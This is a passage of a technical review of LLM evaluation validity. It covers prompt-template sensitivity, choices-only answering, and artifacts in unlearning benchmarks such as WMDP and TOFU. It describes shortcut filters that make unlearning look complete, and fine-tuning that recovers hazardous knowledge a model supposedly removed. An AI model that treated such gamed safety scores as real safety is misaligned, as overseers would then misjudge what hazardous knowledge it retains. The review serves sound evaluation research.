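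Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The templates differed in wording, in how they asked for the answer and in whether they labelled options with letters or numbers. The rigid scoring method compared the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and used rules or word overlap for written answers. The researchers then had each model write its answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether they matched the answer key.

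Their strongest comparison is Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, on the science questions of ARC. Scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When it wrote its answers and the judge marked them, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points. Twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the figure is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

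A model that had not undergone unlearning therefore scored no better than guessing under one template, even though about 90% of its written answers on the same material were correct.

The next table shows how well the rankings from different templates agreed. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over all pairs of templates:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here *K* is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model *k*'s ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models gives 0.8.

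| Benchmark | Models compared | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on long texts) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the three multiple-choice rows, the rigid method uses the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge marks answers that the model wrote. Written answers gave steadier results, but these rows do not show that the flexible judge was the reason, because the type of answer and the scoring method changed together. The MATH row suggests that writing the answer may matter more, since both methods marked written answers and careful rules that recognise equivalent formulas were as stable as the judge. NarrativeQA is better evidence against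 rigid scoring itself, because both methods marked written answers and the judge's rankings agreed much better than those from word overlap.

The GPQA results are harder to reconcile with their argument. Even with the judge, the correlation for the four open models was only 0.50, lower than if two separate pairs of adjacent models had swapped ranks. Adding the three commercial models raises it to 0.90. Adding a few models with clearly higher scores would raise the correlation even if the order of the others were no more stable.

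The human check also shows that the answers themselves changed. People marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Rigid scoring cannot explain this, because people did the marking, and neither can random sampling, because the models used greedy decoding. On ARC, which was much easier for Gemma-2, correctness varied with the template on 14% of the questions.

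Hua and colleagues have good evidence that probability-based scoring made the models they tested look much less stable than the models' written answers were. But they go too far in calling the remaining sensitivity to prompt changes minimal, at least on difficult material.

### Do size and tuning help?

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger models and models fine-tuned on instructions or chat were less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Including solved examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that use all of it.

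Their measure is not accuracy but how much the influence of particular words changes. They take the log-odds that a model gives to the correct answer, mask words in the question and options, and calculate how much each combination of words contributes beyond its parts. For two words *a* and *b*, this *interaction* is

$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset),$$

where *v* is the log-odds with only the words in brackets left unmasked. Qin and colleagues compute the interactions under two templates with the same meaning. They divide the change in each strong interaction by its average size and take the mean.

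One example question asks which animal does not lay eggs. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, which counts as a change of 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which counts as 2, the maximum. Any change of sign counts as 2, even when the new value is close to zero, so the measure may exaggerate some changes.

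In the cases that Qin and colleagues examined closely, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even though the answer stayed the same. A stable answer may therefore depend on contributions that happen to cancel out. But the measure also uses the probability of a single answer token, so it doesn't show that written answers would be unstable and can't settle the dispute with Hua and colleagues.

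Studies of accuracy give less reason to think that larger size or instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to the prompt. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in accuracy in every size of Llama 2 and in Falcon both before and after instruction tuning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites results by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

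These findings conflict less than they seem to. A small model that scores near chance under every prompt has a small spread because it has little accuracy to lose. The spread can grow as models improve, but it must shrink again when they get nearly everything right. Accuracy spreads can therefore rise with model size even while the internal measure falls. None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, but unlearning researchers often use open models similar in size to those studied, such as Zephyr-7B.

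Sadrieh's own experiments on four models indicate why a better template is not a general solution. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual questions came from how particular templates interacted with particular questions. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. Training on several phrasings improved accuracy the most, but it did not reliably make results on individual questions more stable. A method that resolves conflicts between the weight updates from different phrasings nearly halved the variation on fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy.

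### What a report should state

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats instead of one score. The report should also give the number of formats, because the range grows as more are tested. A dozen may be enough for some purposes. On ARC, Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same variation and agreement between rankings as more than 100. The paraphrases also don't need much checking, since removing the faulty ones barely changed the rankings that Mizrahi and colleagues obtained from their combined scores.

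How to combine the scores depends on the use. Mizrahi and colleagues propose the average over all instructions for developers presenting a new model, and the maximum for someone who will build one fixed prompt into a product. For a service in which users write their own prompts, they combine the two:

$$\text{combined score} = \text{maximum} \times \big(1 - (\text{maximum} - \text{average})\big)$$

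On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B tied for first place with a maximum of 0.74, but its average was only 0.17. Its combined score was 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32.

The worst case on the forget set of an unlearning test is the highest score across prompts, rather than the lowest as in a capability test, because anyone seeking the knowledge can try other prompts. Suppose an unlearned model scores 26%, 27%, 25%, 31%, 44% and 27% with six prompts. The mean is 30%, which many papers would call near-random, but the model still scores 44% with one prompt, well above what it would get by guessing. Since the highest of several scores is partly luck, the tester should confirm it on new questions, as Mizrahi and colleagues advise for choosing a best prompt.

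Results for individual questions are also useful, but they need the right baseline. If a tester counts a question as remembered when any of six prompts yields the correct option, a model that guesses independently among four options each time will appear to remember about 82% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁶). Testers also need to run the base model with every prompt, because a forget score of 25% is no evidence of unlearning if the base model scores 25% with the same template, as Gemma-2 did on ARC.

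## Tests that can be answered without the question

Researchers look for dataset artifacts by hiding part of each question and checking whether a model can still answer it, since varying the prompt does not expose them. Two papers from 2018 used this method on natural language inference, the task of saying whether one sentence follows from another.

### Cues in the second sentence

In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and must say whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Researchers built SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, by showing crowd workers photo captions and having them write one hypothesis per label for each caption.

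Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had developed habits, probably to write quickly. For a true hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or reason that the caption didn't mention. For a false one, they used words such as "nobody", "no" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and included a neutral hypothesis ending with "to catch a stick".

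Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, yet it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from several kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%.

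Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. It beat the majority baseline on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI. To find the words that gave labels away, they calculated how often each word *w* came with each label *l*:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

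All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted in SNLI were in contradictions, and so were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

The cues in other datasets were different. In one, software had made false hypotheses by swapping words, and many of them were ungrammatical. Another asked about properties such as whether something was sentient, and the network could correctly reject "The campaign was sentient" because campaigns never are. Poliak and colleagues treat this case separately because the network is using a fact about the world, even though it isn't comparing two sentences as the task was meant to require. The difference between using such facts and using cues in the wording also complicates the newer multiple-choice studies.

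The cues also raised the scores of models that saw both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three strong models, and the best scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. The rest may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the cues exactly.

Deleting the easy pairs can create new cues. If a tester removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will mostly appear in entailments and neutral pairs, and so become a cue for those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a more recent attempt to solve the problem, again trains a model on hypotheses alone as part of its approach.

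### Options without a question

A multiple-choice test can have the same fault. Take this invented question: "Why do bakers leave bread dough to stand before baking it?"

- A. To cool it
- B. To dry it
- C. To give the yeast time to produce the gas that makes the dough rise
- D. To darken it

In a choices-only test, the model gets the four options but not the question. It could still find C by picking the longest option, which takes no knowledge of baking. It could also choose C because it describes a process, while the other three are short and vague. Or it could infer from "yeast" and "dough" that the question is probably about why dough needs time to rise, and answer that.

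*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave this test to four open models: Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). It used ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common option letter, scores about 25%.

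The models beat the baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. Larger versions of Llama 2 did better than smaller ones. The models were given solved examples in a prompt, whereas the 2018 classifiers had to be trained on the dataset.

People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. To check for such differences, Balepur and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed near the majority baseline on ARC. This suggests that HellaSwag contains strong patterns that a model can learn from the dataset, and that the large models' success on ARC depends more on what they had learned beforehand. The ARC result is weaker evidence because ARC has far fewer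 training questions, and T5 may not have seen enough of them to learn a subtle pattern.

### Memory, comparison or a good guess at the question

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for these scores. The first was that the models had memorised the test during training. To check this, they showed each model the question but removed anything that could distinguish the options, by leaving them blank, omitting them, or repeating the correct one four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin.

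That makes memorised letters an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out memorised wording. A model that had memorised the text of the right answer but not its letter would fail all three versions, and would still pick that answer in a choices-only test.

The second explanation was that the models compared the options with one another. Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with a four-option score, they gave a model 1/*n* points if it accepted *n* options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so Balepur and colleagues concluded that preferences for individual options didn't fully explain the results. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at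 a time. (They left Falcon out of this comparison because it scored too poorly.)

The scoring weakens this conclusion. Suppose a model rates four options separately and gives them a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being correct. It accepts all four and gets 0.25 points, even if the first is correct and choosing the highest-rated option would have found it. Some of the apparent benefit of comparing options may therefore come from reducing each separate rating to yes or no.

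For the third explanation, each model tried to reconstruct the question from the options, then answered the question it had written. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the ordinary choices-only prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did better with their own question than with a random one from the test, so the invented questions carried useful information.

Some of the invented questions were close to the originals. One ARC item asks what scientists look for to identify places where large meteoroids have struck the Earth. Given only the options "carbon deposits", "volcanic materials", "strike-slip faults" and "bowl-shaped craters", Llama 2 produced a question about the possible results of an asteroid impact and chose the craters. Balepur and colleagues examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 got right by this method. In 43 of them, at least one option answered the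 invented question, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. Among 50 items that Llama 2 got wrong, none of the invented questions had the same meaning as the original.

A high choices-only score can come from knowledge as well as from artifacts. To pick the craters, the model has to recognise what the options might have in common and know what an impact does to the ground, which is the fact the item tests.

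But inferring the question can't explain all of the choices-only accuracy. In another sample of 100 items, the question Llama 2 inferred was answerable but different from the original in 57 cases. A person who answered those questions scored 29.3% on average. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions were still relevant to the right answer, but 57 items are too few to distinguish 29.3% from the 25% expected by chance. They conclude that artifacts could account for the rest of the accuracy.

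### Separating shortcuts from inferred questions

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into a rule for checking benchmarks. Their example has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it guesses that the question is about recycling. BenchMarker counts only the first kind of success as a flaw:

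1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see the options alone, reason step by step, choose one and guess the question. A majority vote settles the result.
2. A model judge compares the guessed question with the real one.
3. The tool flags the item if the models chose the right option and the guessed question did not match.

On 271 items, the best judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61.

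The rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The models solved 83% of its items without the question, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. It flagged 12% of the sampled items from MMLU and 31% of those from HellaSwag. Removing the flagged items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models. When the models were given the question, their average accuracy across the benchmarks was lower on the flagged items (73%) than on the others (77%).

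The models may have guessed some of the flagged items correctly without any cue. If three models guess independently on a four-option question, at least two will be right about 16% of the time (3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³). MMLU's 12% is below that rate, so it doesn't show that MMLU has any shortcuts.

Guessing the question correctly doesn't prove that the model used it to choose its answer. The model could choose the longest option and then guess the question, or it could recognise the whole item from its training data. Recognition is a real concern for TruthfulQA, because BenchMarker also found 47% of its items online. The drop from 83% to 6% probably includes some items that the models remembered.

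### Filtering an examination for judges

A benchmark's owner might test each item with the question hidden and delete any that a model can still answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine had published for appeal court judge candidates.

Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the options of every item in eight random orders, without the question. He rejected an item if Haiku picked the right option at least five times, which would happen on 2.7% of items by chance. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The filter kept 8,128 items, and Haiku scored 20.4% on them without the question.

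GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without the question. Some other results follow. The expected score is what a model would get from its preference for certain letters alone:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} a_j k_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of the model's answers that are letter *j*, and $k_j$ is the share of items on which *j* is correct.

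| Model | Score without the question (%) | Expected from letter preference (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B shows why the correction matters. It answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them, so it scored above 25% while making almost no use of the options' content.

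### Why one model's filter does not protect against the next

A filter can remove only the items that the filtering model can solve. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option items. Both a weaker and a stronger model can spot a cue in 200 of them, only the stronger model can spot one in 300 more, and the remaining 500 have none. If each model guesses when it sees no cue, the weaker one scores 40% without the question and the stronger one scores 62.5%.

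Now suppose the tester removes the 200 questions that the weaker model can solve. On the remaining 800 it can only guess, and it scores 25%. The stronger model still solves 300 and guesses a quarter of the other 500 correctly, so it scores 425 out of 800, or 53%, on a test that looks clean when checked with the weaker model.

The filtering model's own score is poor evidence even about the cues it can detect. Suppose Haiku always gave the same arbitrary answer to any given item, and a quarter of these answers happened to be right. The filter would delete exactly those items, and Haiku would score 0% on the rest, even though the test had never contained a cue. Haiku's actual score of 20.4% is below chance for a similar reason, since the filter kept items on which Haiku tended to choose a wrong option. Most of the other models shared some of these tendencies. Ten of the 12 that Ovcharov first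 compared with Haiku chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of the items, whereas independent choices would agree on about 25%.

The filter did remove items that models could often answer without the question. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of those 12 models scored between 52% and 79% without it. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will remain. That should help, but a later model may still use cues that none of the filtering models could. The evidence comes from one examination and one filtering model, so it doesn't show how badly other filters would fail.

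### Why shuffling the options does not help

Shuffling the options does not remove a cue in an option's text, because the cue moves with the option. In the bread question, the sentence about yeast is the longest option in any position. Haiku saw the options in eight random orders during the filtering, and GPT-5.6 could still solve about half of the questions that remained.

Ovcharov checked this on 400 of the remaining items by putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. With this balanced placement, any model that ignores the text averages 25%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50%, and its score hardly varied with position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strongly biased toward the last position, scoring 12% when the correct option was A and 65% when it was D, but it still averaged 36%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27%, not significantly different from chance. A model can therefore have a strong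 position bias and also use the text, and shuffling the options corrects only for the bias.

### What the models recognise

Option length explains little of the result. Choosing the longest option gives 27.8% on the full examination. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option. A rule that picked an option when only its wording was found scored just 12.8%.

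One item suggests a better explanation. The question is what a child under 14 may legally do alone, and two of the options are "Perform minor everyday transactions" and "Perform various everyday transactions". The Ukrainian words for "minor" and "various" look similar, but only the first option matches the wording of the Civil Code. A model that has learned that wording can pick the correct option without the question.

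Models might also answer without the question because they remember the published examination. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, since its wording came from the examiners and not from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may well have seen some of the items. But without the question, they answered those items no better than the others.

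If the models are recognising real law, their choices-only scores partly reflect legal knowledge, as with the campaign that could not be sentient. The examination is still flawed, because a candidate is supposed to apply the law to a question. But the source of the score matters for unlearning, because removing a model's knowledge of the law should lower a choices-only score that depends on it, but would not stop the model from picking the longest option. A choices-only score on a benchmark such as WMDP is therefore not simply the score of a model that knows nothing.

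### Rewriting the options

Changing the wrong options can create new patterns. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions from the same field of law, matched for length. On 197 items, Sonnet's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance, so the rewritten options clearly still carried information about the answer. Someone could do the opposite of what the model suggests, as Ovcharov points out, but ruling out its choice and guessing among the other three would score only (1 − 0.168)/3, or about 28%. Ovcharov's claim that the new version is just as exploitable as the old one is therefore overstated.

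In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which removes any cue in the correct option's original wording. On the English version of MMLU, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 58%. The change also creates a new artifact, because a model that always chooses that phrase will score 100%.

A test can avoid the problem by using options that mean nothing without the question. LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss university law exams, has 1,655 four-option items in which the question lists several numbered statements and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.8% and 64.2% on these items with the question, and both scored 22.8% without it.

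## Artifacts in the benchmarks used for unlearning

Strong models can answer many of the questions in the biology part of WMDP from the options alone, as they can with the Ukrainian examination. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Deep Ignorance* while testing an alternative to unlearning. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and left documents about hazardous biology out of the training text. To judge whether these models lacked knowledge of the subject, they had to know how well a model could score without it.

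### Biology questions that models solve unseen

O'Brien and colleagues gave three open models only the answer options for all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Memory of the test is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models chose the right option on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 aside as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a robust subset. Option length is one obvious cue, since always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions.

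They then tested their own models in the ordinary way, with the questions shown. The "strong" filter had removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training, but in the last stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some.

| Training text | All 1,273 questions (%) | 405 shortcut questions (%) | 868 robust questions (%) |
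|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

(The strong filter's scores on the two parts work out to 39.3% overall, so one of the three figures must be slightly wrong.)

Dropping the shortcut questions lowers every model's score by 5 to 10 points but doesn't remove all the cues. Llama 3.3 got 696 questions right without seeing them. Subtracting the 405 that were dropped leaves 291 right out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. Llama 3.3's figure is almost six standard errors above chance, even though the filter deleted only questions that the model had got right. Cues that only one or two of the three models could use stayed in the robust subset.

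### What an ignorant model would score

Suppose that a model knows nothing about hazardous biology, but solves all 405 shortcut questions by their cues and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

$$\frac{405 + 868 \times 0.25}{1{,}273} = \frac{622}{1{,}273} = 48.9\%.$$

This score of 48.9% is nearly twice the usual target of 25% and only four points below the unfiltered model's score. If a model finds the cue in a share *s* of the 405 questions and guesses on the rest of the test, its expected score in per cent is 25 + 23.9*s*. Finding half of the cues would give 37%. A model with no knowledge of the subject would need to find about a fifth of them to match the 29.7% that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU.

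The 49% figure is based on the assumption, probably too strong, that a model can solve the 405 questions without knowing any biology. Knowing the subject may help, as with the Ukrainian examination, because many of the options are complete statements that a model can reject as false without reading the question. Successful unlearning might remove part of that ability, and the score would then legitimately fall below 49%.

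The scores of the filtered models fit this view. The strong filter closed about half of the gap between the unfiltered model's score and the 25% expected from guessing, both on the shortcut questions, where the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, and on the robust questions. If the unfiltered model had relied only on length for the shortcut questions, leaving out biology texts should hardly have affected its score on them. But the models could see the questions in this test, so the filtered ones may have lacked knowledge that the unfiltered one used to answer normally. The 46% score from choosing the longest option is firmer evidence that a high score is possible without knowledge, because that rule requires no biology.

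The baseline for WMDP biology is therefore above 25% and depends on how well the model uses cues. The filtered models' score of about 40% on the full set is the closest to a direct measurement. That score may still partly reflect knowledge of the subject, because the list of terms missed about 2% of the relevant documents in a check, and ordinary biology may help with some questions.

These cues make unlearning look less effective than it is, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still use them to score above 25%. They can also distort the ranking of methods. A method that damages a model's handling of biology in general will also damage its use of the cues, so its score will fall closer to 25% than that of a method that removes only the hazardous facts.

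Something similar may have happened when O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces the usual internal activations. On the robust subset, the models with circuit breaking scored lower than the filtered models. But after some further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The models with circuit breaking therefore still had the knowledge, despite their lower multiple-choice scores.

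### A heading and a list of names

Other artifacts make forgetting look better because they let a filter recognise test questions by features that real requests may not have. Thaker and colleagues give two examples.

One artifact concerns ECO, Liu and colleagues' method of corrupting prompts on forbidden subjects, which uses a classifier to detect those prompts. In the first version, they trained the classifier for WMDP on the benchmark's questions instead of the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. The standard evaluation software puts a heading with the subject's name above every question. For the harmless MMLU questions, this was often something like "college biology", but the WMDP headings never contained the word "college". The classifier learned to rely on that word and separated the two sets perfectly.

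With the heading, ECO corrupted every hazardous question and no harmless one, so the model seemed to have lost all its hazardous knowledge and nothing else. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the heading, ECO's classifier was right on only 37% of the questions, which is worse than chance. People who ask a chatbot about a virus do not put the name of a college course above the question, so the classifier would misjudge most prompts. Every hazardous prompt it let through would reach a model with all its knowledge intact.

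Liu and colleagues now train the classifier on synthetic questions and hold back the real ones until the evaluation. The near-chance scores quoted earlier for Zephyr-7B come from this later version, which also left the MMLU score at exactly 58.9%. Separate training questions are an improvement, but they do not by themselves guard against a cue that the evaluation software adds to every prompt, so a tester should also run such a classifier with the heading deleted.

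A classifier can do fairly well without the heading, though it seems to need the right kind of questions. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. Used as a filter, it lowered the WMDP biology score to 31.7%, about the same as with RMU, but the cybersecurity score only to 39.8%. They present these results cautiously because the method had access to questions from the test.

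The other example is TOFU, where each question-answer pair contains the invented author's full name. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches the question and the answer for names on the forget list. If it finds one, it replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

This filter blocked every forget question when the task was to forget 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% of the forget questions when the task was to forget 10%. It missed one question-answer pair, which gave only the author's surname. It blocked no questions about the retained authors, and it can't affect the questions about real authors and world facts, because none of them mentions an invented author.

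The filter would not pass TOFU's statistical test in the intended sense. A model that had never seen the authors would make up an answer rather than refuse, and the truth ratio is undefined when every answer containing the name has a probability of zero. But if the model only has to fail the forget questions and answer the others, a filter of a few lines of code does almost perfectly while the model forgets nothing. Outside the benchmark, a misspelled name or a conversation that refers to the author as "she" would get past the filter.

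Both filters exploit their designers' ability to inspect the test. Thaker and colleagues found an even plainer case in work on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests and responses. It comes with separate test data, but some papers based their claims of successful unlearning on results from the training data.

### Questions that the supplied texts do not answer

WMDP supplies collections of texts along with its questions. Developers train a model to forget the texts, and testers then expect it to fail the questions. That expectation is reasonable only if the texts contain the information needed to answer the questions.

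Hu, Rostami and colleagues (*SHRED*, 2026) checked this after their unlearning method had lowered the cybersecurity score by only about 3 to 5 points. They took the words of at least seven characters from each question's correct answer, left out very common ones, and searched the supplied texts for the rest. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

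A text can share a word with a question without helping to answer it. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that the text would have helped answer the question in only one. In another, the shared word was "address", which meant a location in a program's memory in the question and the identifier of a network device in the text. They conclude that the texts contain the knowledge needed to answer roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

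That estimate is very rough. One in five of 46.1% is 9%, slightly below their range, and with a sample of only five, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The texts could therefore teach the answers to anywhere from almost none of the questions to a third of them. Hu and colleagues treat 46.1% as an upper limit, but their search would miss answers made up of short words or numbers, as well as facts that a text states in different words. They also did not inspect any of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may be just as inflated. They had an interest in the result, since the mismatch gives them an excuse for their own method's weak score.

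Two other observations support the general point, however. When Thaker and colleagues trained their classifier on WMDP's texts, it did no better than chance at recognising WMDP's questions. They attribute this to the difference between scraped articles and multiple-choice questions, so the result is evidence of a mismatch in form more than in content. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, describe the existing collections as mostly harmless text, and wrote new sentences for each question they wanted a model to forget.

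The mismatch makes a precise method look worse than it is. Suppose that the texts teach 15% of the questions, and that the base model answers 44% of the questions correctly, whether or not the texts teach them. A method that removed exactly what the texts contain, and left the model guessing on those questions, would lower the score from 44% to

$$0.15 \times 25\% + 0.85 \times 44\% = 41.2\%.$$

The method has done what its developers trained it to do, even though a drop of three points looks like failure. To bring the score near 25%, a method has to make the model fail many questions whose answers were never in the texts.

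RMU, which brought Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score close to chance, seems to do this. In the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues reproduce, RMU also cut the model's score on MMLU's computer security questions, which it was supposed to keep, from 65% to 45%. On MMLU's virology questions, the score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%. The MMLU average barely changed, because most of its subjects are unrelated to either field. When Liu and colleagues used RMU to make the same model forget law, its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, similarly fell from 74.1% to 37.0%.

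Broad damage of this kind may be acceptable to a developer who wants a model to be useless for cyberattacks. Hu and colleagues still consider WMDP useful for measuring whether a model retains its ability in a hazardous field. But a low score is then evidence that the method disrupted the field as a whole, not that it removed particular texts or facts.

### Scores that rise after retraining

Testers often check a low forget score by retraining, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model on a small amount of data to see whether the score recovers. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered a model's score on WMDP biology to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the base model's 64.4%. Retain examples are not supposed to contain the forgotten facts, so this suggests that the model still had them.

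The argument assumes that the same training would not help a model that had never learned the facts. Feng and colleagues tested this on TOFU, which they turned into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that came out before TOFU and so could not have seen the authors. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others they had held back. Accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly, even though the authors have no connection with one another and learning about some should not help with the rest.

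Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations connecting the questions about different authors, but they do not say what these correlations are. GPT-4 invented all the authors, so the correct answers may well resemble one another in content or style. Another possible explanation is that a small model may start out bad at multiple-choice questions, and some practice with the format could raise its score on any multiple-choice test.

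O'Brien and colleagues tested this second explanation on their own models. They fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples from MMLU's training data, after removing anything on hazardous biology. Both gained only about two points on the robust WMDP subset. But their models had already been trained on many questions in this format, so practice might have helped Phi-1.5 more.

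Whichever explanation is right, a retraining test needs a comparison with a model that never saw the forgotten authors. Suppose an unlearned model's score on the forget questions rises from 30% to 55% after retraining on questions about retained authors, while the comparison model's score rises from 28% to 45% with the same training. Seventeen of the unlearned model's 25 points could then come from cues or practice, and only the other eight are evidence that it still had some knowledge of the forgotten authors. Without the comparison, a tester might attribute all 25 points to hidden knowledge and underestimate how much the model had forgotten.

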